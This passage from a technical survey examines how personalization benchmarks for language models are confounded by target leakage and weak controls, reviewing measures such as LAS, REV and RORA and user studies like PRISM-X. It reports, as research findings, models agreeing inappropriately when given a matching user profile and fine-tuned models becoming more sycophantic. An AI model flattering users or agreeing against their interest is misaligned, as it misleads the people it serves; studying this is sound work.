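The person or, in automated tests, the model judging a response can also have the wrong context. In *UXBench Pro*, a reward model compares responses written with and without a user's profile, which has seven coarse entries, such as age group, region and how often the user gives feedback. When the reward model was not given the profile, it preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When it was given the profile, that share fell by 7.7 points to 54.8%.

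Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift, or about 4.4 points. The paper concludes that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user, not from the presence of profile text alone. The result supports only part of that conclusion, because 43% of the shift remained with the scrambled profile.

Some of the effect that genuine matching doesn't explain may come from scrambled profiles that happened to be right. Genuine matching explains 66% of the effect for expressive users but only 34% for silent ones, who give almost no feedback. Silent users and those who give feedback only occasionally make up 65.6% of the test. If scrambling meant exchanging profiles between users, a silent user would often have received the profile of someone similar, and the swap would have changed little.

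A separate test on real users' choices between two responses gives clearer evidence that the reward model uses the profile. Adding the true profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. A placebo profile with no meaningful content changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven entries changed it by 7.3 points. Reversing only the user's expertise had a large effect on choices about style, while changing the region had almost none. But a stricter test of whether the model applied technical expertise correctly found no significant effect.

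*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Gulaya, the founder of a personalization company, split historical autobiographies in half. A model turned one half of each into a "behavioral specification", a description of how the person reasons that was about 7,000 tokens long. The other half supplied questions about what the person did in particular situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and five LLM judges scored its answers against the original text from 1 to 5.

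For the 13 people in the swap test, the correct specification raised the average score by 0.35 points over no context. Gulaya also gave each person someone else's specification, assigned in two ways. Random assignment raised the score by 0.15 points. Adversarial assignment, which paired people from distant cultures and periods, lowered it by 0.25 points. For example, a 19th-century German Egyptologist received the specification of Olaudah Equiano, an 18th-century writer who had been enslaved.

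The correct specification thus has an advantage of 0.20 points over a random person's and 0.60 over a very different person's. Gulaya treats the adversarial result as the main one because a negative effect is stronger evidence that content matters. The result does show that content matters, but a very different person's specification is an easier test of personalization than a random person's. On LaMP-2, the advantage of the right history shrank as the replacements became more similar to it, and deliberately choosing dissimilar people increases it.

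The averages also hide large differences between people. For nine of the 13, the model's predictions scored higher with a randomly assigned other person's specification than with none. For the Egyptologist Georg Ebers, a random person's specification added 0.79 points, more than the 0.52 that his own added. In another case, the model had to predict how the conquistador Hernán Cortés would react to an offer of physical help. Given the specification of Sunity Devee, an Indian memoirist, it correctly predicted that he would refuse, but attributed the refusal to spiritual discipline. That answer scored 4.6, compared with 4.8 for the answer based on Cortés's own specification.

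The scores were also low because the model often noticed the swap, which has little to do with preferences. In 60.6% of the responses with a wrong specification, it pointed out that the description did not fit the person named in the question. When asked about Mary Seacole, a 19th-century nurse, it noted that the specification described someone from the Spanish conquest and declined to make a prediction, and the judges gave that response 1.4. If the model can detect a swap, the score partly measures how it reacts to an obvious mistake, so the name and other identifying details should fit the replacement specification.

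### A large drop can come from bad behavior

A model may respond strongly to the right person's context and serve that person worse because of it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each targeting one invented persona and designed to elicit agreement when the model should object or add a qualification. They sent the messages to 14 models with no profile, the matching persona's profile, or another persona's profile.

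The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another persona's profile, the wrong-user control, changed it little. The matching profile raised the rate for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). If the score simply measured agreement with the user, the wrong-user control would make this increase look like successful personalization.

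The messages and profiles also come from the same personas, which may explain part of the contrast. A message written to exploit one persona's beliefs clearly relates to that persona's profile but usually not to another's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and do not use it to estimate how often the problem occurs in real use.

### Why a leaky context passes the control

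Target leakage makes the wrong-user drop larger. In the brownie example, the persona inferred from the labeled pair favors the reply with packaging advice. A persona swapped in from someone else's choice between two dinner suggestions describes a user who wants a vegetarian option, so it favors neither brownie reply. The model then defaults to the direct reply, which it generally prefers, and gets the item wrong. Many such failures across a benchmark produce a large drop, even if none of the personas describes a lasting taste.

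On the made-up benchmark from the start, the model scores 60% without a context and 79% with one. It could reach 79% if all the contexts are clean, if 30% leak and it scores 70% on the rest, or if 47.5% leak and the rest are useless. If another user's context neither helps nor harms, the model scores 60% after the swap in all three cases. The drop is therefore 19 points whether or not contexts leak, even though leakage causes all of it in the last case.

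Choosing a similar user does not solve this. A persona inferred from another person's item on the same subject, like the retrieved personas discussed earlier, contains no hint about the test pair, so the drop still includes the loss of the hint as well as any loss of personal information. Leakage therefore needs a separate check. Romanova and colleagues, for example, searched the histories for copies of the test articles and found one exact copy among 1,605 items. Removing the 9.7% of items closest to their own histories changed the gap between using a user's own history and a similar user's only from 3.6 points to 3.7.

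### Keeping the user and changing the item

The missing control keeps the same user but swaps in a context derived from another of that user's items. If a benchmark infers a persona from each labeled pair, the tester takes two pairs from the same person and swaps their personas. Each persona still describes the right person, but it was inferred without the label of the item it now accompanies.

Under the same assumptions, and if a clean context from one item is equally useful on another, this control separates the three cases.

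| Made-up benchmark | Own context | Another user's context | Same user, different item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts clean | 79% | 60% | 79% |
| 30% of contexts leak | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| 47.5% leak, the rest useless | 79% | 60% | 60% |

Writing A for accuracy, the wrong-user drop becomes the sum of two parts:

A(own) − A(other user) = [A(own) − A(same user)] + [A(same user) − A(other user)].

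The right bracket measures what carries over from one of the user's items to another, which is closest to what most people mean by personalization. The left bracket measures what is specific to the item. This includes any leakage, but also legitimate information, since a user may want something unusual on one occasion and say so. A large value in the left bracket is therefore a reason to check how the contexts were made, but it does not prove a leak.

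A change of topic can distort the comparison whether or not the user changes. A persona inferred from someone's question about tax may not help with the same person's question about brownies. The tester should use the user's item closest in topic to the one being tested, and an equally close item from the other user.

The control also misses leaks that all of a user's contexts share. If a model writes one persona from all of a person's choices, including the test item, every context for that person contains the same hint, and swapping one for another changes nothing. Near-duplicate items cause a similar problem. The replacement must therefore come from an item that is separate from the test item and not a near copy of it. Any wrong-user control needs the same care, and Romanova and colleagues' checklist includes a rule against using the test item's answer to construct a replacement.

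None of the swap tests that Romanova and colleagues compare uses this control on contexts written from labels. The closest test is in LaMP, where random documents from the user's own history still improved results. A user's other items can therefore help, but those histories were not written to explain a labeled answer, so the comparison does not test for leakage.

The control needs at least two labeled items per person, which rules out datasets that do not record who made each choice. It can be run on *WikiPersonas* and on the Chatbot Arena data that Ryan and colleagues used.

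## How can one measure how much of the label a context gives away?

The tests described so far compare scores under different contexts. Researchers who study written explanations met the same problem some years earlier, so they have tried to measure the leak itself. They often judge an explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the answer, and an explanation can do that by stating the answer.

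Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human-written explanation mentions "a good time". On a collection of such questions, a model answered more accurately from the explanation than from the question. It got 84.8% right when it saw the explanation and the options but not the question, about 69% with the question but no explanation, and 90.4% with both.

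### Adjusting the score for leakage

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a correction for leakage when measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer is a small language model trained to make predictions from the question, the explanation or both. If it can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. By this test, about 85% of human explanations for commonsense questions leak, as do about 97% of those for natural language inference.

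Hase and colleagues don't regard it as a fault when an explanation gives away the label, since a good explanation usually points to its answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a persona or a rubric, whose author should not have known the label.

For each item i, let gᵢ be the observer's result with the explanation minus its result without it, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With n₁ leaking items and n₀ others, the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is

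LAS = ½ [(1/n₁) Σ gᵢ over leaking items + (1/n₀) Σ gᵢ over non-leaking items].

Suppose the context reveals the label for 60 of 100 items and raises accuracy on those items by 30 points. On the other 40, it raises accuracy by 5 points. The raw gain is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 points, and the gain on non-leaking items is only 5 points.

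The adjustment stops the larger group from dominating the score, but leaking items still get half the weight. If 90 of the 100 contexts leaked, with the same gains in each group, the raw gain would rise to 27.5 and the adjusted score would stay at 17.5. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out that the measure is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do. With 99 leaking items, the one remaining item would get half the weight, and its gain can only be −100, 0 or 100 points. With the same gain on the leaking items, the adjusted score would be −35, 15 or 65.

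Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a case where LAS ranked explanations the wrong way round. They had a model write some explanations from all the relevant information and others from the label alone. The label-only explanations can't describe the reasons for an answer, yet they scored 0.068, compared with 0.047 for the others.

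Reporting only the gain on non-leaking items, 5 points in the example, does not reliably correct for leakage. The observer classes an item as non-leaking when it predicts the wrong answer from the context alone, so these items include misleading contexts as well as clean ones. The observer also misses leaks. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 examples, they could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the observer had classed as non-leaking.

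The correction can still change which explanations score best. On commonsense questions, the observer predicted one model's outputs with 92.3% accuracy from the question and the model's explanations, and human answers with 90.1% accuracy from human explanations. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3. Some of that reversal comes from subtracting what the observer could predict from the question alone.

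Asking people to rate the explanations would not have exposed the leaks, because the best predictor of a high rating in Hase and colleagues' survey was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by showing explanations only during training. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's verdicts on film reviews in which the words that explain each verdict are marked. The student then predicts the teacher's verdicts on new, unmarked reviews, so an explanation that only encodes its own verdict doesn't help.

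One check used a worthless code that marked the first tenth of a review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A reader with access to the marks at test time could score 100%. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these marks scored 82.8%, below the 91.5% it scored when trained without marks. When the marks instead showed the words the teacher had paid most attention to, the student scored 93.9%.

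Moving a persona to another item from the same user, as in the control described earlier, follows the same logic.

But this kind of test measures something different from immediate usefulness. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared it with a test in which a judge reads the explanation and immediately predicts the answer. For explanations that list important words in a fixed template, results from the two tests had weak or negative rank correlations. Similarly, a persona could be a good instruction for one reply but a poor basis for learning about its user.

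### Usable information

Accuracy doesn't measure a model's confidence. If a context raises a model's probability for the chosen response from 60% to 95%, the model still picks the same response and its accuracy doesn't change. Several newer measures are therefore based on usable information, a quantity calculated from the model's probabilities.

Let Y be the label, C what the model already has, and A the text to be measured. For a given family of models, let H(Y | C) be the lowest average of −log f(y | C) that any model f in the family can reach, where f(y | C) is the probability it gives to the correct label. The usable information in A is then

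I(A → Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | A, C).

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 50% on every item without a persona and 80% with one, H falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, so the persona supplies 0.68 bits of usable information per item. The information is called "usable" because the amount depends on the models. A persona in a language that none of them can read supplies no usable information, even if a person could infer the label from it.

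*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* uses this quantity to ask how much survives when a model condenses a person's ratings into a short description. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles, and a smaller model learned to predict ratings from them. The share preserved is

I(profile → new ratings) / I(example ratings → new ratings),

with the item being rated known in both cases. If the examples supplied 0.20 bits per rating and the profile 0.15, the share would be 75%. On the four large datasets, which cover opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, it stayed above the 70% mentioned earlier.

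The researchers tested on ratings that the profile writer had not seen. If the test ratings had been among the examples, the formula would have counted copied answers as preserved information.

The opinion dataset has only 77 questions, so randomly splitting each person's ratings may still have put similar ones on both sides. The ratio would not reveal this, because a near-copy makes both the examples and the profile more informative.

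Another of the paper's experiments suggests a way to limit leaks in advance. Instead of writing a profile for each person, the researchers assigned everyone to one of eight shared profiles. These predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did on the opinion and toxicity datasets. The choice among eight texts can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about a person, far too little to record the roughly 70 answers a typical participant gave in the opinion survey. However, the shared profiles lose detail, and they were clearly less predictive than individual ones on hate speech and moral judgments.

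Usable information by itself doesn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate clue. A persona copied from the label supplies a great deal of it.

### Subtracting the restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to count only what an explanation adds to a bare statement of the answer. Their method has three steps:

- A model turns the question and its answer into an empty explanation b. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b says that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.
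- One model, g′, learns to predict the answer from b alone, and another, g, learns to predict it from b together with the real explanation r.
- The score is the difference in log-probability for the answer y: REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

An explanation that only repeats b should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero. On commonsense questions, REV gave restatements low scores, while LAS gave them high scores. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did on 230 examples, but LAS did not.

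REV's weakness is that the subtraction caps it at −log g′(y | b), since g can't give the answer a probability above 1. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 50%, a real explanation can add at most 1 bit. But b contains the answer, and if g′ learns to copy it from b and gives it a probability of 99%, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.014 bits.

### Neutralizing the leaky words

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *RORA* and instead train the predictor to disregard the words that leak. They first train a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Such a classifier can't follow an argument, so the words it relies on are likely to be shortcuts. The researchers identify these words by measuring how much each one contributes to the classifier's predictions, averaged over the dataset.

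Next, a language model rewrites the suspect words as if each possible answer were the correct one, while the question and the true label stay the same. For example, "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False" with the same label. Finally, a larger model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything whose link to the label changes between versions. The score is the log-probability this model gives the answer minus the log-probability given by a model that sees only the question.

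Blanking out the suspect words didn't work in early trials. A gap before a verb can show that the missing word was a negation, so the model learned to use the gaps as clues, much as the missing codes revealed the diagnosis in the pneumonia competition.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanations list relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. A good measure should give these facts a high score, give them about the same score with the answer appended, and give the answer alone a low score. The measures use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

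| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA behaves as it should. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks, as Pruthi and colleagues had warned. REV did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the explanation didn't determine the answer without the list of options.

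RORA's scores for single explanations correlated at 0.36 with human ratings, which is modest but far better than REV's 0.05. Its results also depend on the strength of the penalty, and a very strong penalty made the model ignore useful content too. RORA also doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

### Why preference pairs need a different measure

These methods can't be applied unchanged to preference pairs. Benchmarks usually show the two responses in random order, so the label is a position, A or B, that a coin toss decided. For any context c, then,

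P(label = A | c) = ½.

A classifier that reads only the contexts will score 50% even if every context gives the answer away. For example, "The user wants the reply with packaging advice" doesn't help a model that can't see the replies.

LAS would fail without any warning. Its test for leaking items would do no better than chance, so both groups would contain the same mix of leaky and clean contexts. In the 100-item example, both would show an average gain of about 20 points, and the "adjusted" score would equal the raw gain.

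REV would have the opposite problem. The natural empty persona is one that names the preferred reply, and once a model has that persona and both replies, the real persona can add nothing. RORA's simple classifier, given only the contexts, would find no suspect words. A version for preference pairs would have to look for words that a context shares with only one of the two replies.

The leak is in the match between the context and a response, so any measure has to include the responses. Let x be the prompt and y₁ and y₂ the responses. Suppose that each pair has two contexts, c⁺ written with knowledge of the label and c⁰ written without it. The effect of that knowledge, in bits, is

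H(Y | x, y₁, y₂, c⁰) − H(Y | x, y₁, y₂, c⁺).

If a model gives the chosen response a probability of 70% with c⁰ and 90% with c⁺, its log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.15 bits, a difference of 0.36 bits, though its accuracy doesn't change. The Chatbot Arena experiment made this comparison using accuracy. Here, as in that experiment, part of the difference may come from legitimate information about the user that the author of c⁰ lacked.

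### Four probes for preference pairs

Most benchmarks have only one context per pair, and their users can't request another. Some simpler probes can still show how easy the match is to find.

**Word overlap.** The tester counts the words each response shares with the context and picks the response with more. This needs no model, and its accuracy shows how well word matching alone can predict the label. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) published results for this method on dialogue in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They gave crowd workers invented personas and had them chat in character, so the messages were responses written from the context. Software rejected messages that copied the persona outright. A model then had to pick a speaker's actual next message from 20 candidates, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

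| Method | No persona | Original persona | Reworded persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of weighted words | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Network that selects relevant persona lines | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

The original persona almost doubled the score of simple word matching, despite the ban on copying. *Personalized RewardBench* has the closest figures for preference pairs, but it gives average overlaps without converting them to an accuracy.

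A tester can also train a small classifier on several surface features. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does this for tests of truthfulness and reasoning, using six features of the text. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 on one test of invented facts, 0.715 on the well-known TruthfulQA and 0.509, close to guessing, on a test of physical common sense. Those datasets have no personas, so the result concerns cues in the items themselves. To extend the method to personalization, a tester could add each response's overlap with the context as a feature and record how much the AUC rises.

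High word overlap doesn't prove a leak, since a request for packaging advice will share words with a reply that gives it. It is useful to report a model's accuracy separately on the items that word matching gets wrong.

**Paraphrasing the context.** If a model's gain disappears when someone rewords the context, the model was relying on the wording. The last column of the table above shows a published example, in which other crowd workers rewrote each persona without reusing its content words. For instance, "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry". Word matching lost its whole gain. The network kept 3.6 of its 19.1 points, but only when trained on reworded personas. A version trained on the originals scored 30.2% with a reworded persona, slightly less than with no persona.

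Not all of that loss is due to wording. The workers could also replace a trait with a related one, turning "I like basketball" into "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which removes real information. A stricter test would require each rewrite to keep the same meaning. Even then, the probe would detect only leaks that depend on particular words. The brownie persona, for example, would still favor packaging advice if it described someone who "thinks about logistics beforehand".

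One test is to **withhold the prompt**, so that the model sees the context and both responses but not the question they answer. If accuracy barely falls, the model can pass by matching texts, without working out what the user's preference implies for the question. The closest published result is from Wiegreffe and colleagues, where a model chose well from the explanation and the options alone. On a later version of the same dataset, accuracy was 68.6% without the question and 80.8% with it, so the explanations there depended more on the question. None of the preference benchmarks discussed so far reports this test. A high score is a reason to check how the contexts were made, but it doesn't prove leakage, because a plain instruction such as "keep it short" would also let the model choose correctly without the prompt.

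One measure is how often a reader who sees the prompt, the context and both responses can guess which response the context was written from. Balepur and colleagues' accuracy check, described earlier, is similar. But a context written in advance can also fit one response better, so a high rate of correct guesses means little without a comparison.

One can reverse the guess by showing the reader a response and having them pick its context from many. A context fitted to that response should be easy to pick, whereas a general profile should suit many responses about equally well. Zhang and colleagues tried this with whole conversations, and word matching identified the speaker's persona with 94.3% accuracy when it was mixed with 100 others. Their speakers had been told to play those personas and talked about themselves a good deal, so this is probably near the highest accuracy one would see.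 For preference pairs, the other contexts should come from questions on the same topic, so that the reader can't find the right one by topic alone.

### Removing the leaky items

Once a probe has flagged the leaky items, a tester can recalculate the scores without them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this when scoring how useful the first part of one model's written reasoning is to another model. That part sometimes already contains the answer, so the researchers built detectors to find and remove such cases. On a set of difficult science questions, removing them moved six of the 12 models by three or more places in the ranking. The ranking changed much less on mathematics and law-school admission questions.

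The detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.82 on F1 against hand-labeled sentences. F1 penalizes both missed leaks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Leaks would be harder to detect in preference pairs, because a reasoning trace leaks by stating a known answer, which software can search for, while a persona can leak through an ordinary description of a user. With any detector, the tester should drop every flagged item, including those the model got wrong, to avoid the bias that probably affected the film-recommender study.

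## Do high scores show that a model follows stated preferences in use?

A benchmark with no leaky items can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. One reason is that researchers often use a single accuracy figure to support four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model reads the context | Its choices change when someone removes, swaps or reverses the context |
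| It obeys an explicit preference | It follows instructions that people wrote themselves, including ones that go against its usual choice |
| It infers an unstated preference | A user's earlier behavior helps it on separate items, and helps more than a similar user's behavior does |
| It serves real users better | People who don't know which system is which prefer its responses to those of a good generic model |

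Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the next. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a person selects, then proposes ways to tailor a report. An LLM judge given a synthetic user's profile picked the tailored proposals over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, so the profiles clearly affected the proposals. But in an early trial, five real users liked tailored and generic proposals about equally often.

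### Ranking responses and writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether reward models that rank finished responses well also help a language model write well. They used reward-guided decoding, which steers the language model without retraining it. At each step, the system considers the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

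log π(token | text so far) + λ r(token | text so far).

Here π is the language model's probability, r is the reward model's score, and λ is the weight on that score. The reward model can be general or adapted to the user's past choices.

Their policy accuracy measure applies the same formula to finished responses. It sums the token values in each response and counts how often the chosen response gets the higher total. It therefore tests the combination that generates the responses, not the reward model alone.

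A reward model's own accuracy only weakly predicted its policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two scores rank a set of methods, was 0.08 to 0.31 on summaries of Reddit posts and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Ignoring ties, two scores rank a pair of methods in the same order about 54% of the time when τ is 0.08 and about 66% of the time when it is 0.31. On the Reddit summaries, one personalized reward model was 77% accurate alone but 50% to 55% accurate when combined with a language model. The language models scored 62% to 65% without it.

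Policy accuracy still doesn't show what a model would write. To test this, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their own papers. A model writes a title for each abstract, and the test measures its word overlap with the author's title (ROUGE-1, here on a scale from 0 to 100). In the ranking test, the rejected title comes from a similar paper. The team first used titles written by a language model, but simple classifiers could detect signs of machine writing in them.

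The table shows results for a 7B language model.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | | | 45.5 |
| General reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| General reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Personalized reward model (LoRE) | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| Personalized reward model (PReF) | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
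| Random examples from the same author in the prompt | | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples from the same author in the prompt | | not tested | 48.9 |

The general reward model beats LoRE by 19 points in ranking accuracy, but titles written with either one overlap equally with the authors' own. PReF ranks little better than chance, yet titles written with it overlap almost as much. Across methods and model sizes, Kendall's τ between accuracy and word overlap was −0.11 to −0.15 for reward models and −0.02 to −0.16 for policies. Each comparison covers fewer than ten methods, so the true correlations could easily be zero, but these results provide no reason to choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy.

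The ranking test may explain part of this disconnect. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often identify the chosen title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. The general reward model's score of 85% suggests that this works well.

Putting examples of an author's earlier choices in the prompt worked best for language models with 3B parameters or more, but for the 0.5B model it was worse than no personalization. At 7B, the most relevant examples added 3.4 points of overlap, though some of that gain may not come from personalization. Examples also show what academic titles look like in general, and an author's closest earlier paper may share words with the test title. Testing with another author's examples would help separate these effects, but the comparison doesn't include this.

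Rezk and colleagues also show that it is misleading to let a reward model grade the writing it steered. The general reward model scored the outputs it had steered above unsteered ones in 99.9% of cases, but overlap with the authors' titles rose by only 0.5 points.

### A later test with the same rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* reports more encouraging evidence. It used six reward models to improve a 0.5B language model's responses in two ways. In best-of-16 selection, the language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The table ranks the six reward models by their average accuracy on the benchmark and by the quality of the resulting responses.

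| Reward model | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 (7B) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork (8B) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork (1B) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork (3B) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

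For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO they add up to 22, and ρ is 0.37. The makers conclude that benchmark accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model. Six models are too few to support that, since random rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Leaving out just one model, InternLM2 (1.8B), would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The same caution applies to the benchmark's lead over two older ones, whose correlations were 0.03 to 0.14.

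The two sets of ranks aren't independent either. The LLM judge graded responses to the benchmark's questions using the same rubrics that had been used to write the benchmark's pairs. A reward model that scores responses higher for covering many points could rank well in both sets without serving the asker better in any other way. The judge is a separate model, so this is less circular than letting a reward model grade its own results, but it isn't an outside check.

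The six reward models also never saw a user's profile, so even a perfect correlation would show only that the benchmark identifies reward models that are good at guessing from the question what the asker wants. It would not show whether they can use a context.

### Letting people judge for themselves

The most direct evidence on how well models serve real users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked with four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100.

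| Version | Share of first responses chosen as best | Average rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with settings learned for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | |
| Given a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Tailoring to the individual accounts for only about 1.5 of the 5.8 points. Without the version trained on everyone's choices, all 5.8 would have looked like a benefit of personalization.

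The descriptions in the prompts were legitimate contexts, because all the information in them was collected long before the new conversations. Some contained only demographic details, and others added a summary of the user's earlier statements and choices. The information was reasonably current, since 92% of participants agreed that their old statement of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Even so, participants liked the responses less than those of the unmodified model. Length explains much of this, because the model wrote shorter responses when it had a description, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. Most participants tested an 8B or 70B model that is now old, and stronger models may use descriptions better. But the result shows that a legitimate context can fail to help the person it describes.

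Users' ratings are also an incomplete measure of good service. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, and participants rewarded this. Conversations lasting a few minutes can't show whether sycophancy is good for people in the long run.

Simulated users would have been cheaper but much less informative about individuals. When GPT-4o played each participant, it reproduced the average popularity of the four versions almost perfectly. But it identified the participant's favorite only 40% of the time when it read the participant's conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' ratings matched their own rankings 69% of the time.

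LLM judges can also give high scores to output that only appears personalized. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to act as if it knew the user well raised a judge's personalization score by 369%, although neither model had any information about a user. In the research-assistant study, 21 users found nine common kinds of error that the automated measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four LLM judges could predict which outputs the users had disliked, and none did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

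### Why benchmark scores and use diverge

Leakage is one possible cause of a gap between a benchmark and real use, but it can't explain the disappointing results in *PRISM-X*, because the contexts came from earlier data and the users judged new conversations.

Another cause is that real contexts contain mistakes. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts about users from conversations. Annotators found problems with a further 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. For example, the model might conclude from one translation request that a user was learning French. A benchmark that supplies a correct persona doesn't test this extraction step.

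Models also have to decide when a fact matters. The annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given prompt, whereas LLMs considered 40% to 60% relevant. A persona written to explain a preference pair removes this difficulty, because its author has already selected the trait that matters. A persona with only one or two traits makes the decision easier than it would be in use, even if it wasn't written to explain the pair.

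The choice of dataset can matter as much as the method. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, define the room for personalization as the gap between what a non-personalized model can score and how consistently each user chooses. Their three datasets differ widely:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Items on which any users disagree | Accuracy of the majority choice for each user |
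|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Synthetic, built from opposing preferences | 100% | 51% to 59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 33% to 93% |
| TL;DR | Human annotators comparing summaries | 49% | 81% to 87% |

The synthetic users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent by construction, so a personalized model could gain more than 40 points over the majority choice. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. If that means about 90% accuracy at best, a personalized model could gain only 3 to 9 points on TL;DR. Their experiments fit this pattern, with large gains from personalization on P-SOUPS and small ones on TL;DR. A method can therefore look excellent on one dataset and nearly useless on another even without target leakage.

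None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. A high benchmark score followed by a low score in use is a reason to look for leakage, but it doesn't show that leakage occurred.

### A cleaner order of work

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. A test maker could work in this order:

1. Fix the context before anyone writes a response, and don't edit it later.
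2. Record what each author saw. The record should cover whoever wrote the context, the responses and the labels, including any models, and the judge of any later test.
3. Hold out both users and items. The test should include people whose data played no part in training, and near copies of an item should stay on the same side of the split.
4. Include contexts that people wrote about themselves. The PRISM participants described the AI behavior they wanted in two to five sentences before they talked to any model, so this is feasible on a large scale.
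5. Report all the controls on the same items. These are no context, a contradictory context, a similar user's context, a context from another of the user's items, simple word matching, and a model trained on everyone's choices.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides a good example of the first step. Its method adds context to questions that leave out important details. Language models saw only the question and wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up might be whether the user has high blood pressure. GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers to serve as the context. Neither stage used any responses to the original question, so nobody could fit the context to them.

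This produced contexts for 1,881 questions, with about nine follow-up questions each. In a sample, human annotators considered 76% of the follow-ups important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

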